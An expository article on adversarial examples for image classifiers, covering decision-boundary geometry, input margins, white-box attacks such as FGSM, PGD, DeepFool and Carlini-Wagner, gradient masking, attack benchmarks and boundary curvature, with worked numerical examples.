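# Potential adversarial samples and the geometry of decision boundaries in white-box attacks

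## Decision boundaries and adversarial examples

An image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Someone who knows the network's internals can often change the pixels of a correctly classified picture, by an amount too small to notice, so that the network misclassifies it. The changed picture is called an adversarial example, and researchers have studied this weakness intensively since 2013. Some pictures are misclassified after a smaller change than others, which raises the practical question of whether anyone can tell, without attacking them, which correctly classified pictures a tiny change would push into a wrong class.

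Nazemi and Fieguth (2019), in *Potential adversarial samples for white-box attacks*, proposed using a second, simpler classifier to identify in advance which test images seem likely to yield adversarial examples if attacked. They call these unaltered images "potential adversarial samples", whereas most of the literature uses "adversarial sample" for the perturbed input. Han and Rubinstein (2017), in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, for instance, use the term for a crafted input that resembles a legitimate one and causes a misclassification, and Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision*, use it the same way.

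### How the problem came to light

Attackers were evading classifiers before deep learning became dominant. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the subject, traces the first systematic work to linear spam filters. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first published in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) showed how to evade nonlinear classifiers too, which for a while were commonly thought to be harder to evade. They attacked support vector machines (classifiers that separate two classes by the widest gap available) and small neural networks by following the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input changes the classifier's score fastest. In one demonstration, they altered a handwritten 3 until a linear support vector machine classified it as a 7, although it looked only faintly like a 7. They also disguised malicious PDF files by adding innocent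 keywords, and five to ten additions got almost every file past a linear support vector machine.

The neural networks seemed more robust in the PDF test. Biggio and colleagues attributed this to the score being nearly flat over large regions, which made the search stall before moving. Once they added a term that pulled the search towards legitimate files, attacks on the networks succeeded far more often, so a failed attack is weak evidence that an input is safe.

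Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They looked for the smallest change that would move an image into a chosen wrong class while keeping every pixel value in its legal range, and they approximated the answer with a general-purpose optimiser called L-BFGS. The method found adversarial examples for every sample they tried on every network they studied, including AlexNet, then a leading network for classifying photographs. Random noise did far less harm. On one small network for handwritten digits, adversarial changes averaging 0.058 per pixel (on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1) reduced accuracy on the training images to zero. On the same network, random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors, and noise of size 0.3 caused errors on 5% of images.

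*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) points out that linear classifiers are also vulnerable to adversarial examples, although many readers thought the flaw was specific to deep networks. The linear case is convenient to study because one can work out exactly why the vulnerability arises.

Most experiments on the subject use one of three image collections. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, including 10,000 for testing. ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs, and most researchers use a version with 1,000 classes.

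### Class scores and the boundary between them

For each input x, a classifier with K classes computes K numbers called logits, one per class, and predicts the class with the highest logit. The softmax then converts the logits into probabilities without changing their order, so the logits alone determine the prediction.

*Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues, 2018) defines the decision boundary between classes i and j as the set of inputs at which their scores are equal, f_i(x) = f_j(x). Only ties for the highest score affect the classifier's prediction, so its overall decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two highest scores are equal. This boundary divides the space of possible images into regions, one or more per class. An adversarial example lies close to a clean image but on the other side of the boundary.

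Most deep classifiers have a structure that makes half of this picture simple. As Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, set it out, the network is a feature extractor h followed by a linear head. The extractor, which contains nearly all the layers, turns the image into a list of numbers z = h(x), its features. The head then computes each score as a weighted sum of them:

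f_k(x) = w_k · h(x) + b_k

Here w_k is a list of weights for class k and b_k is a constant, the bias. In feature space, the space containing z, the boundary between two classes is flat, and the distance to it follows from elementary geometry. In pixel space, the same boundary can bend and fold in any way that h makes possible.

An attacker changes pixels, so whether an attack succeeds depends on the input margin, the distance in pixel space from the image to the decision boundary. This margin is intractable to compute for a deep network. One forward pass gives the exact logit margin, the highest logit minus the second highest, but Elsayed and colleagues warn that the two margins have little in common besides the name.

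### The size of a change, and what the attacker knows

Calling a change "tiny" requires a measure of its size. The change r is a list with one entry per pixel value. The L2 norm of r is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The L-infinity norm is the largest absolute value of any entry, so a limit on it caps how far any single pixel value can move but lets the attacker change all of them. A limit on the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the entries, caps the total change.

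The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change an attack may make, measured in a chosen norm. Ngnawé and colleagues use ε = 8/255 in the L-infinity norm for CIFAR-10, which lets each colour value move by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps. If an attack changes all 3,072 values in an image by the full amount, the L2 length of the change is about 1.74, so a budget can't be interpreted without its norm. The right norm depends on the application. Biggio and colleagues argue that it should reflect the attacker's effort or cost, and for PDF files they counted added keywords, which is an L1 budget.

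Attacks also differ in what the attacker can see. A white-box attacker can read the network's parameters and compute its gradients, while a black-box attacker sees only its inputs and outputs. Zhang and colleagues divide black-box attacks into those that query the network many times and those that build the perturbation on a substitute network, then try it on the target network.

Zhang and colleagues also remark that outsiders almost never have white-box access in practice. But a network's owner always has it, and so does anyone who downloads a published model. Secrecy may also protect a model less than it seems to. When Biggio and colleagues withheld the trained classifier from the simulated attacker and provided only 100 samples for training a substitute, evasion succeeded only slightly less often.

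### The input margin

The input margin of a clean input x is its distance to the nearest decision boundary in input space, or the size of the smallest perturbation r for which x + r gets a different label from x. An input is vulnerable at budget ε when its margin is ε or less, except possibly when a point lies exactly on the boundary. If we knew the margin of every image in a set, we could identify the vulnerable ones by selecting those with margins of ε or less.

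How interesting the cut is depends on how the developer trained the network. Adversarial training is a defence in which the developer generates adversarial examples against the current network throughout training and teaches it to classify them correctly. Szegedy and colleagues tried an early form on MNIST with a constantly refreshed pool of such examples, but generating them took too much computation for the method to be practical at the time.

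In an undefended network, every input may be close enough to the decision boundary to be attacked within the usual perturbation budget, and Ngnawé and colleagues doubt that margins are very meaningful in such networks. In an adversarially trained network, only some inputs are vulnerable, so there is a meaningful distinction to detect. The same can be true of an undefended network if the budget is small enough, because its inputs still differ in their distance from the boundary.

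For a linear classifier with two classes the margin has an exact formula. The classifier computes a single score, f(x) = w · x + b, and answers according to its sign, so the boundary is the set where f(x) = 0. Adding r to the input changes the score by w · r. To reach the boundary, that change has to cancel the score:

w · r = −f(x)

Hölder's inequality limits how much a change of a given size can achieve. It states that |w · r| is at most ‖w‖_q times ‖r‖_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The q-norm is the dual of the p-norm: L2 is its own dual, and L-infinity and L1 are duals of each other. Combining the two lines gives

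‖r‖_p ≥ |f(x)| / ‖w‖_q

Some r always reaches this bound, so the input margin equals the right-hand side, which is the score divided by the dual norm of the weights. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) explain in *DeepFool* that, for the L2 norm, the best r is the perpendicular from the input to the boundary. For the L-infinity norm, the best r moves every coordinate by the same amount, each in the direction that lowers the score's absolute value.

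Take weights (3, 4), bias −5 and the input (3, 1). The score is 9 + 4 − 5 = 8.

| Norm of the change | Dual norm of the weights | Input margin | A nearest boundary point |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | √(9 + 16) = 5 | 8/5 = 1.6 | (2.04, −0.28) |
| L-infinity | 3 + 4 = 7 | 8/7 ≈ 1.14 | (13/7, −1/7) |
| L1 | larger of 3 and 4 = 4 | 8/4 = 2 | (3, −1) |

The L1 attacker puts the whole budget into the coordinate with the largest weight. Biggio and colleagues saw this with the PDF files. Against a linear classifier, their attack raised the count of one keyword to its cap, then moved on to the keyword with the next largest weight.

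A high score alone doesn't show that an input is a safe distance from the decision boundary. Doubling the weights and the bias raises the score to 16, but it also doubles the dual norms, so every margin in the table stays the same.

With more than two classes, the same argument applies to each difference between scores. If the model predicts class i, the margin is the smallest value of (f_i(x) − f_j(x)) / ‖w_i − w_j‖_q over all other classes j. The class with the nearest boundary need not have the second-highest score. Suppose the scores are 10, 8 and 7, and the weight differences have dual norms 1 for the second class and 3 for the third. The boundary with the second class is then 2 units away, while the boundary with the third is 1 unit away.

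The formula also explains why adversarial changes affect the score more than random noise does, at least in the linear case. Suppose a classifier for MNIST-sized images has 784 weights, each 0.1 or −0.1, and gives an image a score of 4. The L1 norm of the weights is 78.4, so changing every pixel by 0.051 in the direction that lowers the score brings the image to the boundary, provided that no pixel would leave its allowed range. If the direction of each pixel's change is random, the contributions mostly cancel, and the score typically shifts by about 0.14. Both changes have the same size in every norm, but the adversarial one shifts the score about 28 times as much.

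### Why the exact margin is out of reach for deep networks

Many networks use a unit called the ReLU, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. For a fixed pattern of on and off units, the whole network is a linear function, and the formula above applies. But each pattern holds only in its own region of input space, and a network with n such units can have up to 2^n patterns. The nearest part of the boundary may lie in any region within range.

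Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method runs in polynomial time in the worst case. Their solver is much faster than brute force because it can ignore many of the units. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, report that verifying one data point on a network with 300 hidden units can still take hours. They also proved that, for the L1 norm and unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer that is even approximately right, to within a factor of roughly the logarithm of the number of units.

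For small networks, the smallest adversarial perturbation can be computed exactly. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) describes a method that assigns each ReLU a binary variable and uses an integer-programming solver to find the smallest L-infinity change that makes a wrong class's score equal the correct class's. The method repeats this for every wrong class and keeps the minimum. Such formulations are practical up to a few thousand ReLU units, according to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026). Verification is an active field, and Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) counted eight teams at its yearly contest in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. But verifiers still either approximate or use more computation to get a complete answer (*Improving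 Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, 2026).

For larger networks, one can only bound the margin from above and below. Any successful attack gives an upper bound, since the boundary cannot be farther away than the adversarial example. A verifier that replaces each uncertain ReLU with a pair of straight lines gives a lower bound. On small networks, the fast lower bounds of Weng and colleagues were two to three times smaller than the exact value and more than 10,000 times faster to compute. Both bounds must still be computed separately for every image, and Ngnawé and colleagues consider repeated attacks too slow for a system that has to judge each new input as it arrives.

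Hence the search for proxies, quantities that are cheap to compute and that rank inputs in nearly the same order as the true margin would. The logit margin is one candidate. Another, which Elsayed and colleagues use in training, borrows the linear formula and puts the network's local slope in place of the weights:

(f_i(x) − f_j(x)) / ‖∇f_i(x) − ∇f_j(x)‖_q

where ∇f_i(x) is the gradient of score i with respect to the pixels. For a linear classifier this is the exact distance to the boundary between i and j. For a deep network it is a guess that the slope at the image persists all the way to the boundary.

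## How white-box attacks find the boundary

White-box attacks depend on the same guess, but most of them check it as they go. They take a short step along the slope, compute the slope again at the new point, and carry on from there. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, sort these attacks into two families. Fixed-budget attacks look for the most damaging change within a perturbation budget, and minimum-norm attacks look for the smallest change that alters the label:

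- Fixed budget: choose r to maximise J(x + r, y), subject to ‖r‖ ≤ ε
- Minimum norm: choose r to minimise ‖r‖, subject to x + r getting a label other than y

Here y is the correct class and J is the loss, which grows as the network gives the correct class less probability. J is usually the cross-entropy, −log p(y | x). Both families must also keep every pixel value within its legal range.

A classifier with a single input shows the difference between minimum-norm and fixed-budget attacks. Let f(x) = x² − 1, and suppose the classifier chooses class A when f is positive and class B when it is negative. The boundary consists of two points, −1 and 1, with class B between them. Starting from x = 2, in class A, a perfect minimum-norm attack moves to 1, a distance of 1. A perfect fixed-budget attack with a budget of 1.5 moves to 0.5, where f has its lowest value within reach, −0.75. Its success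 proves that the input margin is at most 1.5, but we can learn little else about the boundary's location from the size of the change.

A fixed-budget attack tests whether an image is vulnerable at one perturbation budget, while a minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest perturbation that makes the network misclassify the image, whose size gives a way to rank images. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021), which introduced the FMN attack, points out that a minimum-norm attack needs only one run per image to give a network's accuracy under attack at every budget.

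### Raising the loss within a budget

The simplest fixed-budget attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It changes every pixel value once, by the whole budget:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇J(x, y))

The gradient ∇J has one entry per pixel value, and the sign function replaces each entry with +1, −1 or 0. If the loss were exactly linear near x, no other change within the same L-infinity limit could raise it more. The attack needs one run of backpropagation, which also computes gradients during training.

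These small changes add up to a larger total in images with more pixels. If an attack changes each of n inputs by ε in the direction that helps it, a linear score shifts by ε · m · n, where m is the average absolute weight. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If each has a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, changing every value by 8/255 moves the score by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96, although a single value contributes only about 0.0003. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so the same change would move its score by about 47 if the weights stayed the same size.

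For logistic regression, a linear model with two classes, FGSM finds the worst possible change exactly. With ε = 0.25 and pixel values from 0 to 1, it raised such a model's error rate on MNIST 3s and 7s from 1.6% to 99%. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* hypothesizes that deep networks are linear enough to fail in the same way, because designers favour nearly linear components that are easy to train. A deep network did misclassify 89.4% of the MNIST digits that FGSM altered with the same budget, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. But that budget is about eight times 8/255, and it suits MNIST only because nearly all the pixels are close to black or white.

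One large step can jump right over the wrong class. In the one-input example, FGSM with a budget of 3.5 moves from 2 to −1.5, where f is 1.25 and the classifier still chooses class A. Iterative FGSM, which Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, call the basic iterative method, replaces the leap with many small steps:

x_(t+1) = clip(x_t + α · sign(∇J(x_t, y))), starting from x_0 = x

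If a pixel value has moved more than ε from its original value, the clip operation brings it back to that limit. It also keeps the value in the legal range. With steps of 0.6, the attack on the one-input classifier moves the input from 2 to 1.4 and then to 0.8, so the input is in class B after two steps.

Kurakin and colleagues moved each pixel value by one brightness level out of 255 per step. For a budget of ε levels, they set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives 10 steps for a budget of 8. They attacked Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, on all 50,000 validation images. FGSM halved the classifier's accuracy at the smallest budget, 2 levels, but larger budgets barely reduced it further until about 32. The iterative method lowered accuracy more than FGSM at every budget below 48.

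They also tried a targeted attack, which pushes the image toward a chosen wrong class t by lowering J(x, t) instead of raising J(x, y). They chose the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability, partly because an untargeted attack on ImageNet often only confuses similar classes, such as two breeds of sled dog. The targeted attack made the network misclassify most images even at fairly small perturbation budgets.

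Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) describe in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, uses the same signed steps but can begin at a random point within the budget:

x_(t+1) = Π(x_t + α · sign(∇J(x_t, y)))

The projection Π moves a point that has left the permitted region to the nearest point inside it. For an L-infinity budget, it clips the change in each coordinate to between −ε and ε. For an L2 budget, it shortens the change to length ε. The random start matters where the gradient is zero. In the one-input example, the input x = 0 belongs to class B and has zero gradient, so FGSM and its iterative version leave it unchanged. From a random start at 0.3, steps of 0.4 lead to 0.7 and then to 1.1, which is across the boundary.

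The loss of a deep network has many local maxima, points from which no small move raises it further, and an attack could get stuck on a poor one. Mądry and colleagues checked how much this matters by restarting PGD 100,000 times around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended at maxima about as far apart as random points in the permitted region, yet with very similar losses. The team conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients of the loss would find much better maxima than PGD does. They acknowledged that their runs could have missed isolated maxima with a far higher loss.

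PGD has lasted well. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes it as the standard benchmark attack for evaluating defences.

### Finding the nearest point on the boundary

DeepFool, the attack of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, applies the exact formula for linear classifiers again and again. For two classes, it replaces the score with its tangent at the current point, moves perpendicularly to where the tangent reaches zero, and repeats until the label changes:

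x_(t+1) = x_t − f(x_t) · ∇f(x_t) / ‖∇f(x_t)‖²

With one input, this is Newton's method for solving f(x) = 0. The calculation below starts from x = 2 with f(x) = x² − 1.

| Current point | Score | Slope | Estimated distance to the boundary | Next point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| 1.25 | 0.5625 | 2.5 | 0.225 | 1.025 |
| 1.025 | 0.0506 | 2.05 | 0.0247 | 1.0003 |

The initial estimate, 0.75, is the score divided by the local slope, the same easily computed approximation that Elsayed and colleagues use in training. It is a quarter less than the true distance, 1, because the score flattens on the way to the boundary. The later steps correct this error, but they approach the boundary without crossing it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore multiply the total change by 1.02. After three steps the total is 0.9997, and the multiplication increases it to about 1.02, which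 puts the point at 0.98, inside class B.

With more than two classes, DeepFool computes a tangent for the difference between each other class's score and the score of the originally predicted class. Each tangent gives a flat approximation of a boundary. DeepFool estimates the distance to each of these with the same proxy, the gap in scores divided by the length of the difference in gradients, and steps to the nearest. It then recomputes all the tangents, so the next step may be toward a different class. The method is greedy and is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation.

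In tests on two ImageNet networks, DeepFool's perturbations were more than ten times smaller than those of FGSM. This comparison somewhat favors DeepFool, because it measured size in the L2 norm, while FGSM is designed for the L-infinity norm and spreads its change over every pixel. The comparison with the L-BFGS method of Szegedy and colleagues is fairer, and DeepFool's advantage there was mainly speed. On one CIFAR-10 network, the two methods found perturbations of nearly the same size, but DeepFool took 1.1 seconds per image and L-BFGS took more than 50.

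The Carlini-Wagner attack, from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), turns the search into a trade-off between a small change and a wrong label. In its L2 version it minimises

‖r‖² + c · g(x + r), where g(x′) = max(max over i ≠ t of Z_i(x′) − Z_t(x′), −κ)

Z_i is the logit of class i, t is the attacker's target class, and κ is the logit lead the attacker wants t to have. While t trails, g equals the gap between its logit and the highest one. Once t leads by κ, g stops falling, and the attacker can reduce the total only by making the change smaller.

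The constant c sets how heavily the attack weighs success against the size of r, and the attack has to search for a good value. In the one-input example with κ = 0, g is f(x) when f is positive and zero otherwise. With c = 0.5, the best r has length 0.67, which moves the input to 1.33, short of the boundary. With c = 1 or more, the best r has length exactly 1, which reaches the boundary. On a deep network, the optimiser needs many steps for each value of c, so the attack can use tens of thousands of gradient computations per image.

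Later minimum-norm attacks avoid that search. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) presents the fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB), which works in the L1, L2 and L-infinity norms. Like DeepFool, FAB uses gradients to approximate the boundary by a flat surface and projects onto it, but it also keeps pulling the current point back towards the clean image. Decoupled direction and norm (DDN) borrows from fixed-budget attacks by taking each step under a temporary budget, which it tightens when the current point is adversarial and loosens when it isn't. FMN extends this idea from the L2 norm to others.

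In *Walking on the Edge*, Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019) split the attack into two phases, first reaching the boundary quickly and then moving along it to reduce the distortion. They argue that speed deserves as much attention as distortion because adversarial training runs an attack repeatedly.

### Curved boundaries

On a curved boundary, DeepFool can overshoot, or reach a boundary point that isn't the closest one. In the one-input classifier, it overshoots from x = 0.5, in class B. The score there is −0.75 and the slope is 1, so DeepFool estimates a distance of 0.75 and moves to x = 1.25. The label has changed, so it stops and reports 0.75, although the boundary is only 0.5 from the starting point. From x = 0.1, the slope is so shallow that DeepFool estimates a distance of 4.95, while the true distance is 0.9.

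Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023), in *SuperDeepFool*, found the same fault when they ran DeepFool on real networks. If a perturbation ends exactly on the boundary, shrinking it even slightly should restore the correct label. On a CIFAR-10 network, they could typically shrink DeepFool's perturbations by about 10% before the attack stopped working.

The shortest path to a smooth boundary meets it at a right angle, so the smallest perturbation should be parallel to the gradient of the score where it reaches the boundary, and the cosine of the angle between them should be 1. For DeepFool on LeNet, a small early network, the average cosine was 0.89. On ResNet-18, a deeper network, it was 0.14, an angle of about 82 degrees, so DeepFool was reaching the boundary at a slant, far from the nearest point.

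SuperDeepFool corrects DeepFool's perturbation with a projection. It runs DeepFool until the label changes, then projects the perturbation onto the direction perpendicular to the boundary at that point. Suppose the clean image is at (0, 0), DeepFool arrives at (1, 1), and the boundary there is horizontal. The perturbation has length 1.41, and its vertical part, (0, 1), has length 1. If the boundary is flat, (0, 1) is the point on it nearest to the clean image. If the boundary curves, the new point may fall short of it, in which case the algorithm runs DeepFool again from there.

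The table gives the median L2 size of the perturbations Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues obtained with each of seven attacks. The average number of gradient computations per image is in brackets.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, undefended | ImageNet, undefended | ImageNet, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.26 (14) | 0.31 (23) | 1.36 (34) |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.12 (90,000) | 0.21 (82,667) | 1.17 (52,000) |
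| DDN | 0.13 (100) | 0.17 (1,000) | 1.10 (1,000) |
| FMN | 0.11 (100) | 0.10 (1,000) | 0.82 (1,000) |
| FAB | 0.11 (100) | 0.10 (900) | 0.81 (900) |
| ALMA | 0.10 (100) | 0.10 (100) | 0.85 (100) |
| SuperDeepFool | 0.09 (25) | 0.09 (37) | 0.80 (49) |

ALMA is a minimum-norm attack that adjusts the trade-off between perturbation size and attack success as it runs. SuperDeepFool's lead over ALMA, FAB and FMN is small, and its own inventors ran the comparison, so how little computation it needs is the more persuasive result. DeepFool's error is much larger, with a median nearly three times SuperDeepFool's on the CIFAR-10 network.

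An error of that size changes which images look vulnerable. At an L2 budget of 0.15, DeepFool would count fewer than half of the CIFAR-10 images as vulnerable, while SuperDeepFool would count more than half. Anyone who checks predictions of vulnerability against DeepFool's results would therefore mark some correct predictions as false alarms.

### Masked gradients and short searches

An attack can also fail when the boundary is close, because the gradient carries no usable information. Researchers call this gradient masking. The best-known case is defensive distillation, a training method proposed as a general defence. *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) explains that distillation makes the logits very large, and that standard attacks fail for this reason alone.

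Scaling up a model's logits can make FGSM fail without changing the model's predictions or decision boundary. Suppose the correct class leads the only other class by 5 logits. The softmax gives the wrong class a probability of about 0.0067, and the gradient of the cross-entropy is proportional to that probability. Multiplying every logit by 100 raises the lead to 500 and lowers the wrong class's probability to around 10^−217. In 32-bit arithmetic, that rounds to zero, so the computed gradient is also zero and FGSM adds nothing to the image.

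Carlini and Wagner scaled the logits back down, made two other minor changes to a standard attack, and got the distilled network to give the class they wanted for 96.4% of MNIST images, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. Attacks that work on logits directly avoid this problem. In DeepFool's distance estimate, for instance, the factor of 100 cancels out because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator. But no formula helps where the logits themselves are flat, as they were in the networks where Biggio and colleagues' attacks stalled. At x = 0 in the one-input example, DeepFool would have to divide by zero.

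Too few steps also make a network look safer than it is. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues attacked a network trained for robustness on MNIST, running some attacks for both 100 and 1,000 steps. Cutting the steps from 1,000 to 100 lowered FMN's success rate from 89% to 68% and made ALMA's median perturbation four times as large. The Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded on under 5% of the images despite 90,000 gradient computations, while SuperDeepFool and ALMA (with 1,000 steps) succeeded on all of them. A researcher who had tried only Carlini-Wagner would have concluded that the network was almost invulnerable.

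Removing the limit on how much the attacker may change the image can expose some of these failures. Every attack should then succeed, since the attacker could replace the image with one from another class. Cinà and colleagues treat a lower success rate as a sign that someone has applied the attack incorrectly. One implementation in their tests had a success rate of only 43% on CIFAR-10 with no limit on the L-infinity size of the change.

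### Why evaluators combine attacks

An attack gives only an upper bound on the input margin, so running several attacks and keeping the smallest successful perturbation for each image can tighten the bound but never loosen it. Suppose one attack breaks 40 images out of 100 and another breaks 38, with 35 images in common. Together they break 43, so the robust accuracy is at most 57%, compared with bounds of 60% and 62% from the two attacks separately.

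AutoAttack, a widely used package from 2020, combines three white-box attacks with a black-box one, and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. The black-box attack doesn't compute gradients, so masking them doesn't stop it. The white-box attacks include versions of APGD, which is PGD with a step size that adapts during the search. APGD can use a loss based on a ratio of differences between logits, so multiplying all the logits by 100 doesn't change the loss.

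Even AutoAttack sometimes overestimates robustness. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues replaced its targeted version of APGD with SuperDeepFool and tested both packages on six adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, with an L2 budget of 0.5. Measured robust accuracy fell by about four percentage points on two of the networks, from 66.4% to 62.5% and from 67.6% to 63.4%. On another it rose from 67.6% to 68.4%, so the new package missed some images that the original had attacked successfully. They describe the two packages as about equally effective and present speed as the main gain, since their version needed up to three times fewer gradient computations. The lower figure is the better estimate of true robust accuracy in each case.

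Published robust accuracies are comparable only at the same norm and budget. In 2017, the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 46% accuracy against their strongest L-infinity attacks, while the most robust of the six networks just described kept 82.3% under AutoAttack. Much of the difference may come from the budget, since an L2 budget of 0.5 is far smaller than the L2 distance of 1.74 produced by changing every pixel value by 8/255. Defences also vary considerably at the same L2 budget, where the other five networks kept between 63% and 76%.

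### How the attacks rank

Researchers who propose an attack usually choose the networks, perturbation budgets and computing limits for comparing it with older ones. Cinà and colleagues tried to compare attacks under the same conditions. They ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks against five CIFAR-10 networks, some of them defended, and the more promising ones against four ImageNet networks. Each attack could make at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. For fixed-budget attacks, they added a search for the smallest budget that worked, so that these attacks too produced a distance for every image.

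They scored each attack against the smallest perturbation that any of the implementations had found for each image. On a plot of robust accuracy against perturbation budget, the score is the area by which an attack lowers the curve, divided by the area by which the best results lower it. Suppose the best distances for two images are 1 and 2, and an attack finds 1.2 and 2. Over budgets from 0 to 2, the best results halve accuracy between 1 and 2, an area of 0.5. The attack halves it between 1.2 and 2, an area of 0.4, and scores 80%. A score near 100% means an attack is close to the best known result, which may still be some way from the true margin.

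For L-infinity perturbations on CIFAR-10, the targeted and untargeted versions of APGD scored highest, at 97.6% and 97.5%. Iterative FGSM came next at 94.6%, ahead of plain PGD. FGSM scored 62.9%, the weakest Carlini-Wagner implementations 62.5%, and DeepFool 46.8%. In the L2 norm, DDN and APGD tied for first at 92.9%, while DeepFool's best implementation scored 40.6%, near the bottom. Rony, one of the benchmark's makers, also led the work on DDN, so the team had a stake in one of the top-scoring attacks, though it has published its code for others to check.

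DeepFool scored poorly because it stops as soon as the label changes, leaving most of the 2,000 passes unused. But it was more than ten times faster than DDN in the L2 tests, which may matter more to someone who only wants a rough ordering of many images. Nearly all the leading attacks rescale the gradient so that its length doesn't determine the step length, and none of the winners uses a fixed step size.

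The choice of software sometimes mattered more than the choice of attack. For L1 perturbations on CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9% in its original code but about 26% in a popular library, which restarted the search five times by default and used up the allowance before trying smaller budgets. On ImageNet, the original code's L-infinity score was only 39.1%, compared with 97% for another library's version. Cinà and colleagues noticed that the original used the cross-entropy loss, while the other version used the ratio of logit differences.

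## The shape of the boundary around an input

A minimum-norm attack finds one boundary point near an image. The size of the perturbation doesn't show whether the boundary is just as close in many other directions or whether that point is the tip of a narrow spike. The boundary's shape affects how precisely an attacker has to aim and how accurate a straight-line estimate of the distance can be. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured the distance to the boundary in many directions, as well as its curvature. They describe their work as the first comprehensive measurement of boundary curvature for nonlinear networks.

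### Curvature and its sign

Curvature measures how fast a line or surface turns. A circle of radius R has curvature 1/R, so small circles are more curved than large ones, and a straight line has curvature zero. A surface can curve differently in different directions. Its principal curvatures are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions in the surface, starting with the most curved. The side of a tin can of radius R curves around the can but is straight from top to bottom, so its principal curvatures are 1/R and 0. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and the boundary has one dimension fewer, so every boundary point has 3,071 principal curvatures. Their average is the mean curvature.

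To calculate them, let F = f_i − f_j, where i is the correct class and j the class on the other side of the boundary. The boundary is the set where F = 0, and the gradient of F is perpendicular to it. The shape operator is a matrix that records how much this perpendicular tilts as one moves along the boundary, and its eigenvalues are the principal curvatures. For a direction v of length 1 along the boundary, the curvature is

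κ(v) = −vᵀHv / ‖∇F‖

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of F.

Paiton and colleagues count curvature as positive where the boundary bends towards the clean input, partly wrapping around it like a bowl around a marble. They count it as negative where the boundary bends away from the input on either side of the nearest point, like the surface of a ball beside the marble.

Suppose an image has only two pixels and lies at (0, 0), and the nearest boundary point is (0, 1), directly above it. The table gives the distance an attacker must move to reach each of three possible boundaries through that point, going straight up or 30 or 45 degrees off. The two curved boundaries are circles of radius 2.

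| Boundary | Curvature | Straight up | 30 degrees off | 45 degrees off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wraps around the input | 0.5 | 1 | 1.07 | 1.16 |
| Flat | 0 | 1 | 1.15 | 1.41 |
| Bends away from the input | −0.5 | 1 | 1.28 | never reached |

The input margin is 1 in all three cases, so a perfect attack would need the same budget in each. Positive curvature only makes the exact direction of the perturbation matter less. Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) point out in their review of the field, *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, that how easily an attacker can fool a classifier depends on the distance to the boundary, not on the boundary's shape.

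Positive curvature at the nearest boundary point also has an upper limit. A circle of radius 0.75 that passed through (0, 1) and enclosed the input would also pass through (0, −0.5), which is closer to the input. The radius of curvature therefore can't be smaller than the distance to the boundary when the curvature is positive, though it can be when the curvature is negative.

### Fifty directions from each image

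Paiton and colleagues began by searching for the smallest L2 perturbation that changed an image's label. They then looked for the smallest one at right angles to the first, then the smallest at right angles to both, and continued until they had 50. At each step, a general-purpose optimiser minimised

1 / J(x + r, y) + c · ‖r‖

where J is the cross-entropy loss and c sets how much the length of r counts. The optimiser also had to keep every pixel value legal, produce a wrong label, and keep r perpendicular to all the earlier perturbations. Like any attack, this gives only upper bounds on the distances.

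For a linear classifier with two classes, the search could find only one adversarial direction. The boundary is flat and the first perturbation is perpendicular to it, so every direction at right angles to that perturbation runs parallel to the boundary. With ten classes, the search could find at most nine directions, ignoring the limits on pixel values. Paiton and colleagues found 50 for every CIFAR-10 image they tried, so the boundary must bend considerably somewhere near each image.

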